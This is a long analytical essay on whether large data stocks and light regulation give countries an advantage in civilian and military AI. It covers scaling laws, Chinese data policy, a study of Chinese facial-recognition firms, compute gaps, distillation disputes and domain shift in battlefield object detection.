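# Data-rich countries, lightly regulated countries and the development of military AI

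## The claim and the terms it uses

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces. It ranges from software that plans supply runs or sorts satellite images to weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Much of the underlying technology comes from civilian companies, which work under very different conditions in different countries. In some countries, firms and agencies hold enormous records of what people buy, say and do, and in some the law places few requirements on AI developers. Some analysts, executives and politicians expect these differences to determine which countries lead in AI, and then which have better weapons.

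The claim combines an argument about data with an argument about law. AI systems learn from examples, so a country with more examples should be able to build better systems. Complying with rules takes time and money, so a country with fewer rules should build them sooner and attract developers from stricter places. In its strongest form, the claim is that the two advantages reinforce each other. Weak privacy law makes more data usable, and products built on that data attract users, who generate more data. The armed forces draw on the same engineers and models, and more cautious countries then have to choose between loosening their rules and falling behind. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang combined the two arguments, for civilian AI, in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*. Zhang argues that firms in China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) enjoy both state-granted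 access to data and lenient regulators.

### Data as oil

The first argument borrows its comparison of data to oil from marketing. ICO's *Data as a commodity*, a page from Britain's data protection regulator, records that the British mathematician Clive Humby gave a speech to American advertisers in 2006 titled "Data is the new oil". Humby was thinking of refining as well as reserves, though people who repeated the phrase mostly kept only the idea of reserves. The University of Sheffield's profile *Clive Humby* explains the analogy partly through the work of processing and distilling data before a business can use it.

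Kai-Fu Lee gave it a geopolitical form in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, where he wrote that in the age of AI "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist, ran Google's China business and then founded a venture capital firm in Beijing that invests mainly in Chinese companies, so he had a stake in the forecast. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported that he made the same comparison at the China Development Forum in September 2018.

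Lee explained the reasoning behind the slogan in a Council on Foreign Relations talk, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He began with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which he considered the field's only true breakthrough in six decades. The United States had ten times as many brilliant researchers by his count, but if no second breakthrough is coming soon, they matter less than large numbers of competent engineers applying a known method, and China has plenty of those. Among companies with equal skill and funding, the one with more data then does better. Lee estimated that a Chinese company has three to four times as many users as its American counterpart and collects three to four times as much data on each, because people in China pay, travel, order meals and file taxes by phone. Together, these give the Chinese company nine to sixteen times as much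 data, which he rounded to ten.

The sum counts records, but it doesn't show how much a system improves with ten times as many, or whether records of takeaway orders are useful outside the takeaway business. Lee also pointed out the weak premise himself, saying that another breakthrough might come and that the United States would probably lead it if it did. One did come, with the large language models behind ChatGPT. In January 2025 the business magazine The Wire China looked back at the book and quoted a New York University professor who judged the forecast premature.

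That verdict was soon out of date too. In the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Stanford figures showing that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one, on a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attributes this to cheaper training methods, openly published models and researchers who change jobs, none of which is a store of consumer records.

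A country's *data stock* is the data that its firms and agencies hold or can compel others to hand over. A *data advantage* is access to data that lets a country build a particular AI system sooner or better than a rival. Lee infers a data advantage from a data stock, and governments have started to act as if that inference were safe. Chinese officials announced incentives in 2015 to treat data as a factor of production, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* (2025), and China later became the first country with official data markets. By the end of 2024, governments in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures that require data to stay within national borders, compared with 3 in North America, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

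### What else a model needs

Lee's comparison assumed equal skill and equal funding, but countries are seldom equal in either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists data alongside specialised labour and *compute*, the processing power used to train and run a model. Acquiring all three to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

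A developer trains a network of simple processing units by passing examples through it. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, known as weights. When the network gets an example wrong, the training algorithm shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. After a vast number of corrections, the weights hold the patterns in the data. The data therefore limits what the network can learn, while compute limits how large a network the developer can train and for how long. The engineers' choices determine how much of either is wasted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra compute while the model works on an answer. Both trends make the size of a data stock matter less than it did when Lee was writing.

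The UAE shows how far a country can get in AI without huge amounts of data. It has roughly ten million residents, so it could never match China's number of phone users, but its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon, a language model that by several measures was competitive with models from Meta and Alphabet. Zhang notes the country's capital, cheap electricity and strong state support, and that, unlike China, it had unrestricted access to advanced foreign chips. Data also played a part, though more because the government let local firms train on anonymised hospital records than because the country had a lot of it.

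A country can also avoid most of the expense of training a model by starting with an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the trained weights. Anyone can download and run such a model, so a state with little data and few engineers can start this way.

### The fear of losing work to laxer places

The hospital records are as relevant to the second argument as to the first, because law decided who could use them. Lee also gave law a role. According to a review in Ottawa Business Journal, his book's four ingredients of AI leadership are abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, trained scientists and supportive policy. In Project Syndicate's interview *The Art of AI*, Lee described the Chinese attitude as "pro-tech, pro-experimentation, and pro-speed".

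The second argument depends on *regulatory burden*, which is the cost, delay and legal risk that rules add to building or using AI. A *permissive jurisdiction* is a country whose rules do little to forbid or slow a given activity. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Economists call this *regulatory arbitrage*, which means moving an activity to the place where the rules on it are lightest. A *race to the bottom* may follow, in which governments weaken their rules in turn so as not to lose activity or advantage to each other. Arbitrage can happen without the race, because a government may decide that its rules are worth the loss of a few companies.

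American politicians and companies have voiced the fear most loudly, and Abiri collects many of their statements. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz warned against "European-style regulations" when he announced a hearing on winning the AI race, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI warned that arbitrage would move AI development to places with minimal oversight. These are forecasts from people who would gain from lighter rules, and Abiri treats them as such. He also mentions a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but that does not commit them to moving, and the same testimony includes complaints about scarce capital and talent.

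In another version of the claim, nobody moves. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to the rules of America's allies on the grounds that these rules weaken American firms selling abroad and leave room for Chinese ones. It cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models went from 3 to 13 percent of the global market in the two months after R1. The largest gains came in developing countries, so the increase is weak evidence of what rules in richer allied countries did.

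Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments must trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which countries adopt incompatible rules. The likely compromise is harmonised rules within groups of like-minded countries, though even those will come under strain when the stakes are high.

### Software that advises and weapons that attack

Military AI is too broad a category for a claim about weapons because it includes *decision-support systems*, which propose targets or plans and leave the decision to people. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, was a decision-support system when RANE, a risk intelligence firm, described it in 2024. It searched satellite images and other data for possible targets, but did not verify them or fire at them.

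An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains in a report on the UN talks on such weapons. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by remote control is not autonomous, however advanced it is. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed target description can be enough.

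Ukrainian developers have said that their Saker Scout drone can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object without an operator. This is the manufacturer's claim, and outsiders can rarely establish from public information how much a human took part in a particular strike. The line between human and machine decisions is also less clear in practice than on paper. People tend to trust automated output without enough scrutiny, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias, and an officer who approves every suggestion on a screen contributes little to the decision.

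### From data to weapons

The claim is that a large stock of data or light regulation gives a country stronger civilian AI, that its armed forces turn this into military systems, and that rivals who see or expect these systems respond by gathering more data, cutting their own rules or arming faster.

The best-known evidence for the opening step comes from the economist David Yang and co-authors, who studied Chinese AI companies. According to Zhang, they found that firms with government contracts became more innovative and more commercially successful because the contracts gave them public and private data to train on. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang guesses that this happens because engineers can use one algorithm for both government and commercial customers. The study supports the claim for facial recognition, where the state is a keen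 buyer and holds the data, but it is weaker evidence for fields where neither is true.

Civilian AI becomes military AI partly through reuse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes weapon systems that run on models first developed for civilian purposes, and RANE expects the leaders in civilian AI to lead in military AI because they can draw on the same talent. Two things can prevent a civilian lead from becoming a military one. The first is *domain shift*, the loss of accuracy when a model meets conditions that its training data did not cover. RANE gives the example of an Iranian system trained on Iranian terrain and weather, which would do worse among the trees of Russia. For a similar reason, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that what it calls a "data advantage" can carry over from commerce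 to the battlefield. The second is a lack of *adoption capacity*, the money, skills and organisation a military needs to put a new technology to use.

Rivals can feel pressure before a weapon is finished if they believe one is coming. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University argues that the United States is already copying China's centralised handling of data in the name of AI leadership, at a risk to privacy and democratic accountability. Abiri finds a similar reaction in Beijing, though he infers it from speeches and successive drafts of rules because the government deliberates in private. If both are right, each country's loosened rules prompt the other to loosen its own further.

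### Why two camps are too few

A country can also skip part of the chain. Ukraine had no large store of civilian data and no leading AI laboratory, but after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Western companies went there to train and test military systems because the war produced data they could not get at home. Classifying countries only as data-rich or data-poor, or as strict or lax, misses such cases. A country has at least four separate attributes, which affect different steps in the chain.

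| Attribute | What it covers | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian data | Records of ordinary life that firms and agencies hold or can demand | How well civilian AI performs |
| Combat data | Drone footage, sensor recordings and strike reports from actual fighting | How well military systems perform, with no civilian stage in between |
| Civilian AI rules | Privacy, copyright, safety and content law for companies | How fast companies can build and release AI, and what data they may use |
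| Military AI rules | Targeting policy, weapons reviews and treaties | How soon armed forces may field a system, and with how much human control |

Different people write the rules for civil and military AI, so a government can regulate its companies strictly and its army hardly at all, or the reverse. The Atlantic Council observes that the defence and national security community has largely kept out of the debates on civil AI regulation.

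China, the model case of the data-rich and lightly regulated state, fits only half of that description. It has a vast stock of civilian data, but its civilian rules have bound developers since the summer of 2023, when the government began to require security assessments and content controls for generative AI. Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed their assessment. Zhang nonetheless calls the Chinese approach lenient, and there are grounds for that as well. The final rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and the government tends to relax enforcement of privacy and copyright law when it would slow AI down. Both readings can be right because Beijing strictly controls what a chatbot may say to the public but is lenient about the data a company may feed into it.

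The 2023 rules apply only to products for the public, so they do not cover the armed forces. China has many civilian records but little combat data of its own, because it fought its last large war in 1979, against Vietnam.

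## How stocks of data turn into AI capability

People have to turn China's civilian records into datasets before they can use them to train AI. This takes several stages, each of which also requires permission, engineers, specialists or compute.

### From raw records to a trained model

Suppose a hospital holds a million chest scans. Someone has to get permission to use them and copy them out of the hospital's system, where they may be in an old format with the diagnoses in a separate file. Engineers then delete duplicates, damaged files and patients' names, and convert the rest to a single format. For many purposes the scans also need labels, which give the training algorithm the right answer, such as an outline around each tumour. Radiologists, who are expensive, have to draw those outlines or at least check outlines drawn by software.

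The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, needs no hand-labelled data. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples that people have written or checked. They often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. These later stages need far less data than pretraining, but of much higher quality.

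Chinese officials describe the problem in similar terms. The *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft policy from the National Data Administration, which coordinates China's data policy, describes data as a growing bottleneck for AI. It devotes a chapter to labelling and recommends that software do the first pass and experts correct it. Officials at a November 2026 meeting said that companies that build models used to ask whether any data existed, and now ask whether there is enough of the right data and whether it is good enough, according to a People's Daily report, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (邱 [Qiu], 2026).

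China's government may have the largest data stock in the world. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims of a Chinese lead mistake resources for useful capabilities. Data can go unused because an office won't release it, nobody has labelled it, or it is irrelevant to the task.

### Data that anyone can copy and data that only a state can reach

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi can copy the same pages as one in Beijing, so a large population gives a country little advantage in collecting this text, beyond more text in its own language.

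*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) describes how Chinese technical standards sort datasets into three tiers. General knowledge comes from encyclopedias and internet platforms, and industry general knowledge comes from academic papers, reports and official documents. The standards rate both as low in sensitivity. Industry professional knowledge comes from organisations' internal business systems and is rated highly sensitive. If a country has an exclusive advantage in data, it is mostly in this last tier and in what the state itself records, such as street video, medical files and satellite images.

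The Chinese state holds a large share of the country's data. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 percent of it, but he was making a political point and gave no method for the figure. CSET once argued that a country with nearly a fifth of the world's people has an advantage in gathering many kinds of data. Researchers have measured what a model gains from data, which neither statement covers.

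### What four times the data does to a model's error

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final errors to this formula:

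L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The next term is the error from having too small a model, and the last is the error from training on too few tokens. These errors shrink ever more slowly as N and D grow, respectively, at rates set by α and β.

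Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so on a fixed budget a bigger model means fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the derivation of the best split. If C is the budget and c a constant, then D = C/(cN). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens reduce the loss by the same amount. Since α and β are almost equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about 20 and hardly changes with the budget.

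Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher. Developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text.

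The ratio has held up better than the formula's original numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a colour-coded plot and fitted the formula again. The original numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann's team had itself used for Chinchilla. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding had made things worse. The refit brings the ratio back to about 20:

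L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose one country has 350 billion usable tokens, another has four times as many, and both train a model of 70 billion parameters. The table also includes a third case, in which the country with less data uses as much compute as the other but trains a larger model.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Total loss |
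|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-poor country | 70 billion | 350 billion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 2.02 |
| Data-rich country | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Data-poor country with a larger model | 280 billion | 350 billion | 4 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.99 |

Quadrupling the data cuts the error from limited data by 40 percent but the total loss by only 2.5 percent, because nine-tenths of the total would remain with any amount of data. (The original parameters, before rounding, would give 3.5 percent.) The 2.5 percent reduction is equivalent to the model choosing the next token from 7.2 equally likely options instead of 7.6.

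Even an improvement that small matters. By the same formula, the step from Gopher to Chinchilla lowers the loss by only about 1.3 percent, and it came with the 7-point gain on MMLU. A fourfold advantage in usable text is therefore worth having. The third case is less encouraging for the data-rich country, since its rival gets about three-fifths of the same improvement with no extra data.

The data-rich country also has to pay for four times the compute to benefit from its extra tokens. D is the number of tokens a developer processes, so tokens that a country holds but doesn't process don't enter the formula. Hoffmann's team had more text than it used, so compute limited its experiments. To use ten times the data, the advantage Kai-Fu Lee claimed for Chinese companies, and enlarge the model in proportion, a developer would need about a hundred times the compute.

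The numbers are rough because the calculations apply a formula fitted on models of up to about 16 billion parameters to much larger models, and they treat every token as equally useful. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and others that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better, so a small clean dataset can replace part of a large messy one.

### What has changed since 2022

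Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 75 times the recommended amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such overtraining as a way to get a small model with low running costs. A company that will answer billions of questions with the model may accept the higher training cost. Overtraining uses up text quickly, and by June 2026 Jiang's *The world faces an AI data crunch* was reporting a looming global shortage of AI data.

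One response is synthetic data, training examples that another model or a simulator has generated. The National Data Administration recommends it where real examples are scarce or expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for a stock of data. The developer supplies tasks with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests, and the model produces millions of its own attempts. Compute, good tasks and experts who can write or grade them then become the scarce inputs. Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover any of this, because its L is the loss at the end of pretraining.

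A counter-trend favours countries with particular kinds of records. The Chinese draft forecasts that AI will move from conversation towards robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and developers have no public collection of factory-floor recordings, comparable to the web, to copy. Officials at the November meeting spoke of turning China's advantage in real-world settings into a data advantage. This is probably the strongest case for data-rich countries today, though it depends more on collecting new data than on owning old data.

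### Police cameras and commercial software

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), the study behind David Yang's remarks about Chinese AI firms, provides the strongest evidence that state-held data helps companies. Chinese police forces film the streets and hire private firms to recognise the faces. This work gives the firms access to the footage and sometimes to pictures labelled with people's names. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

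The three economists asked whether this access later helps a firm make software for shops and other private customers. It might not, because engineers working on a police contract can't work on anything else.

They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 won at least one contract. To measure innovation, they counted the new software products and major upgrades that each firm registered with the industry ministry. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network on them to sort the rest by intended customer.

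No record shows how much data a firm received, so the economists used a stand-in, the number of surveillance cameras per person that each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) had already bought. A contract counts as data-rich if the police agency that awarded it was in a prefecture above the median on this measure at the time, and as data-scarce if the prefecture was below it.

The method is called triple differences. Comparing a firm's output before and after its first contract would credit the contract with growth that was coming anyway. Comparing it with other firms over the same period removes trends that affect the whole industry. That still leaves the money, reputation and official contacts that any government contract brings, so the economists also compared winners of data-rich contracts with winners of data-scarce ones. Their equation is:

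y_it = Σ_T β1_T T_it Data_i + Σ_T β2_T T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it is the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. γ_i controls for permanent differences between firms, α_t controls for changes that affect all firms at once, and ε_it is the remaining error. The β1 coefficients measure the extra output after a data-rich contract.

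Firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.0 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce contracts after one year and 1.9 more after three, a difference equal to 20.2 percent of their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers. The commercial estimate dipped to 0.5 after eighteen months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years than before their contracts. The extra data therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the commercial growth that followed a data-rich contract.

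The result could reflect better firms winning better contracts. Winners of data-rich contracts were older, had raised more capital ($35.3 million on average against $19.9 million) and had already written more software. But the two groups' output didn't diverge before the contracts, and the estimate barely moved when the economists controlled for age, funding and past output. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, left out contracts in a firm's home province, or controlled for the contract's value and the wealth of the area. Winners of data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and managing data, so some of the benefit may come from practice in handling large datasets, but controlling for that hardly changed the estimate.

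I find the design convincing for what it covers, which is quite narrow.

The study uses cameras as a proxy for data, counts products without measuring their quality, and relies on a network that sorted products by customer correctly 72 percent of the time. More importantly, it compares Chinese firms with one another, so it can't show that China is ahead of any other country. The result also doesn't carry over to language models, because their text is mostly public. The economists suggest that it could hold for health and satellite data, where most records are government records. Armed forces likewise hold most battlefield footage, but street cameras don't record any of it.

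### Data as a resource that the state manages

Police contracts are a poor way to distribute data because they help only the firms that win them. Beraja and colleagues note that this could discourage new firms from entering and slow the industry as a whole. China has been building a more general system for distributing data. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues trace it from 2020, when the State Council, China's cabinet, named data the "fifth factor of production".

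A 2022 policy split ownership of data into separate rights to hold it, to process and use it, and to dispose of the products made from it. A company could then earn money from public records without owning them. In 2024 the government began to authorise specialised operators to manage and sell access to public datasets under state supervision. In early 2025 it told institutions to set fair fees for commercial use and make public-benefit use free. That March it opened a trial national register of public data.

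The National Data Administration coordinates the effort. Its *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, covering 2024 to 2026, aimed to remove barriers to the flow of data and to train large models for particular industries. The final version of the 2026 dataset plan, issued in June, covers 19 sectors, from healthcare to public security, and five newer fields such as autonomous driving. Under its principle of "physically distributed but logically centralized" data, records stay with the bodies that hold them, while a national platform, on trial since April 2026, provides a searchable catalogue. State-supervised data exchanges handle sales and log each transaction. A 2021 law also requires the exchanges to give data to the police and security services on demand.

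China's official count of high-quality datasets rose from more than 35,000 in June 2025, according to the guidelines that Hoffman cites, to about 120,000 a year later, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Their volume rose from 400 to 1,565 petabytes over the same year. These figures measure supply and don't show how many of the datasets anyone has used to train a model. The official definition of quality also includes a "correct" viewpoint, which has little to do with accuracy.

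Many of the old barriers remain. Hoffman notes that the phrase about distributed and centralised data appeared in a 2015 government plan, so officials have pursued the same goal for more than a decade. NSDPI's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists data silos and local protectionism among the problems still holding China back. In March 2026 the agency's head said that 26 government departments had worked together to choose 104 pilot cases in an effort to reduce fragmentation (World Internet Conference, 2026). An office that shares its records risks a leak and usually gets little in return, which may be why the draft plan devotes so much space to persuading buyers to pay for data.

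The United States relies more on its companies. Jernite and colleagues observe that the biggest American developers already own vast collections of search, shopping and user data, and buy more through private licences. Federal programmes mainly serve scientists. The National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, gives researchers shared access to compute, models and datasets, and the National Science Foundation requires its grantees to plan how they will share their data. The newer Genesis Mission opens federal scientific data to AI developers, but through agreements with a small set of established partners.

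The European Union puts more weight on open publication. Its 2023 rules on high-value datasets require public bodies to release certain maps, weather records, statistics and company registers free of charge in machine-readable form. India's government launched AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets and models, in 2025. Publishing data this way helps small firms and universities, but foreign developers can often use it too. A government that wants a data advantage over its rivals therefore has a reason to keep its best datasets closed, even though opening them would allow more people to use them.

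### Chips as the tighter limit

Even a perfectly organised data stock needs compute, and China is well behind on compute. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) put the centre's capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

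Cottier and Bye work for the research group Epoch AI, whose *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity from satellite images. The size and number of the cooling units show how much heat a building can shed, and therefore how much power its chips can draw. From this and what is known about Huawei's chips, the group estimates that the capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Chips are a bigger obstacle than electricity. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would deliver only 40 percent as much compute.

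One site is a small part of China's total compute, which is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, an estimate reliable only to within a factor of ten. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The same think tank estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI. Under the scaling law, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would do best to train a model a quarter of the size on a quarter of the tokens, so it would run out of chips long before it ran out of text.

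Yet Chinese models are closer to American ones than that gap suggests. By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

### Distillation

A developer short of good data or chips can use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. These examples are already clean and labelled, so they can make up for the shortage of data. They also carry some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger model, which can make up for part of the shortage of chips.

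In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. China rejected the charge that its developers distil "aggressively and maliciously". Its officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models when its terms of service forbid it.

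How much distillation matters is unclear. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold compute advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead, but it observes a lead of about 6.5 months. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that the institute attributes the difference to distillation. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists other things that help laggards catch up, such as researchers changing jobs, gossip between laboratories, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Jernite and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that, by American companies' own figures, the Chinese developers those companies blame had only minimal access to their models, citing DeepSeek as an example.

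The coming year may settle some of this, because American companies are making distillation harder. They increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful as training material, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. The US government has also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that the gap could widen to about nine months, from between three and six. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much is due to lost access to models and how much to lost access to chips, since both are happening at once.

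## What military AI needs from data

Armed forces can use a good language model for much of their office work, but a drone that has to find tanks needs data that the public web and street cameras do not supply. In 2020 the debate was mostly about quantity. In *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, Ryseff (2020) described a common worry that data now mattered more to military AI than elite researchers or fast computers. Ryseff also wrote that Chinese experts saw a lasting advantage in their country's larger population and lax privacy controls. CSET had disputed this a few months earlier in *Messier than Oil* (2020).

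### One application at a time

CSET objects to comparing countries by their total data, because a total that adds meal deliveries to sonar recordings can't show which of two countries could build the better submarine detector. It compares countries separately for each application. The advantage goes to the country that first reaches what CSET calls the experimentation phase, by which point it has stored the relevant data digitally, cleaned and converted it, labelled it, and prepared it for training an algorithm. That country can start building and correcting its system while a rival with ten times as many raw recordings is still sorting them.

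CSET also judges that commercial data, though useful, will matter less for systems used in military operations, because these need data from the surroundings they will work in. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study in the newsletter The Batch, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, which would gain nothing from recordings of city traffic. Beijing's power to requisition such recordings for its army, which Washington lacks, helps little if they are the wrong kind of data. CSET found no country with a clear overall lead in military AI. It thought newer methods might reduce the need for large real-world datasets, but wasn't sure they would work for armed forces.

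### From a city street to a shelled field

The tank is an example of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose engineers train a detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and names it, on a million photographs of city streets. They then mount it on a vehicle and drive it into a field that artillery has been shelling for a month. Training corrected only the mistakes the network made on the street photographs, so it may make others in the field.

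*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on detectors, separates several changes that happen at once. In covariate shift, the images look different, so their distribution, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), does not. A truck covered in mud and half hidden by smoke is still a truck. In label shift, the mix of objects changes or new classes appear. A detector trained on city traffic, for example, has no label for a howitzer. In contextual shift, the surroundings change. A network trained on street scenes learns to use the tarmac and the predictable sizes of vehicles as clues, but vehicles in the field stand under nets among trees or lie on their sides.

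Much smaller changes can also make detectors miss objects. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the example of a detector trained on clear street scenes that misses several cars in foggy ones. A detector trained on ordinary photographs failed to find people and cars in thermal images. More clear street scenes would not help with either problem. The straightforward solution is to label images from the new setting, but an army would need those images before the war began.

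### What general-purpose models carry over

CSET finished its study before the wide use of general-purpose models, which learn from broad collections of mostly civilian text and images. If such a model can recognise a tank after a few examples, some civilian data does transfer to military use.

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a detector for 15 kinds of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the Russian T-90. The part that analyses images had already been trained on a large general collection, and the part that draws boxes around objects had been trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The team then adapted the detector with as few as eight real pictures of each vehicle, or 120 in all, which is far too few to train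 one from scratch. All the pictures came from the web, including the 449 used for testing, so the test can't show how the detector would cope with a drone's view of the same vehicles through smoke.

Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that even large general-purpose models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in niche fields such as the military. Models that link pictures with words have learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs, so their knowledge may not transfer well to the thermal images that armies rely on at night.

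Language models face a similar limit. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, explain that these models became good at writing code because the web holds a lot of it and a program's results are fairly easy to check. There is much less high-quality data on war, which they call a fundamental limitation. They advise armed forces to improve the quality of their data, since a smaller specialised model trained on good data often matches or beats a much larger one.

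But CSET's argument is weaker for the military work that uses civilian material. Military hackers attack the same operating systems and network software that companies use, so a model trained on public code has learned about their targets. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found critical security flaws that had long gone undiscovered. Goldman and Grossman note that smaller specialised models found some of the same flaws.

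Some battlefield software also needs little combat data. Goldman and Grossman describe pixel lock, which Ukraine uses against radio jamming. A drone's operator marks a target before the drone comes within range of the jammers. The software then compares each new video frame with the marked one, finds the patch that matches best and steers towards it. It needs only a recent image of the target, so it doesn't have to be trained to recognise tanks.

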